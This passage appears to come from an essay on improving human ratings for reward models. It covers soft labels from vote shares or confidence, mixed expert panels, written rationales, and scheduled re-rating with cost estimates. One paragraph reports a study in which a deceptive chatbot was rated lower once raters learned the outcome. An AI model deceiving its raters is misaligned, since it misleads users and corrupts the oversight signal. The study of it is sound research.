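Pooled ratings should preserve disagreement among raters. When Liang and colleagues checked their simulated rater against 30 people, they used the majority's choice, which treats a vote of 16 to 14 like a vote of 30 to 0. A developer could instead train the reward model on the share of raters who preferred each answer. Under the formula given earlier, if a share *p* of raters prefers one answer, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A vote of 16 to 14 would then give the preferred answer an advantage of only 0.13 points, while a vote of 27 to 3 would give it 2.2.

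The same formula works with raters' stated confidence. A rater who is 60% sure that one answer is better would add a difference of 0.4 points, while one who is 95% sure would add 2.9. Developers would need to check raters' stated confidence against later evidence, because the British experts who forecast COVID-19 deaths were much too sure of their ranges.

Raters from other fields are most likely to help when they know a relevant fact that the usual raters don't. For the teacher's question about classrooms, that might have meant adding a ventilation engineer to a panel of doctors. Raters should choose separately before discussing their choices, so that the engineer doesn't drop a correct objection because most of the panel disagrees.

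A sentence of explanation can make a rating much easier to revisit. If raters had written "the WHO says it isn't airborne" beside their choices in 2020, a developer could have searched for those ratings when the advice changed. The participants in the RLHS study did write two sentences each, but the researchers used them to remove careless answers, not to train the chatbots.

That study also included a small test of re-rating, in which the same people judged the same conversation twice, a few minutes apart. Learning the outcome lowered the deceptive chatbot's average rating by 1.09 points and barely changed the other chatbot's rating. For consequences that take longer to appear, a developer could set dates in advance, such as six months and two years after the first rating, and have a random sample of old comparisons re-rated on each date. Re-rating only the answers that had led to complaints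 would make the original raters look worse than they were.

New raters should choose between the two answers without seeing the earlier choice. They should judge only which answer looks better now, because hindsight bias would distort any judgment of whether the first rater ought to have known. If 5% of old choices had become wrong, a sample of 200 would include about ten of them, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether a full review is worthwhile.

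Re-rating need not be prohibitively expensive. Liang and colleagues paid participants $1.10 for about five minutes' work. At that rate, having one person re-rate a sample of 200 comparisons would cost about $220, and re-rating all 10,000 training comparisons would cost about $11,000. Specialists would charge far more, which is a reason to send them only the comparisons where the first raters disagreed or had little confidence.
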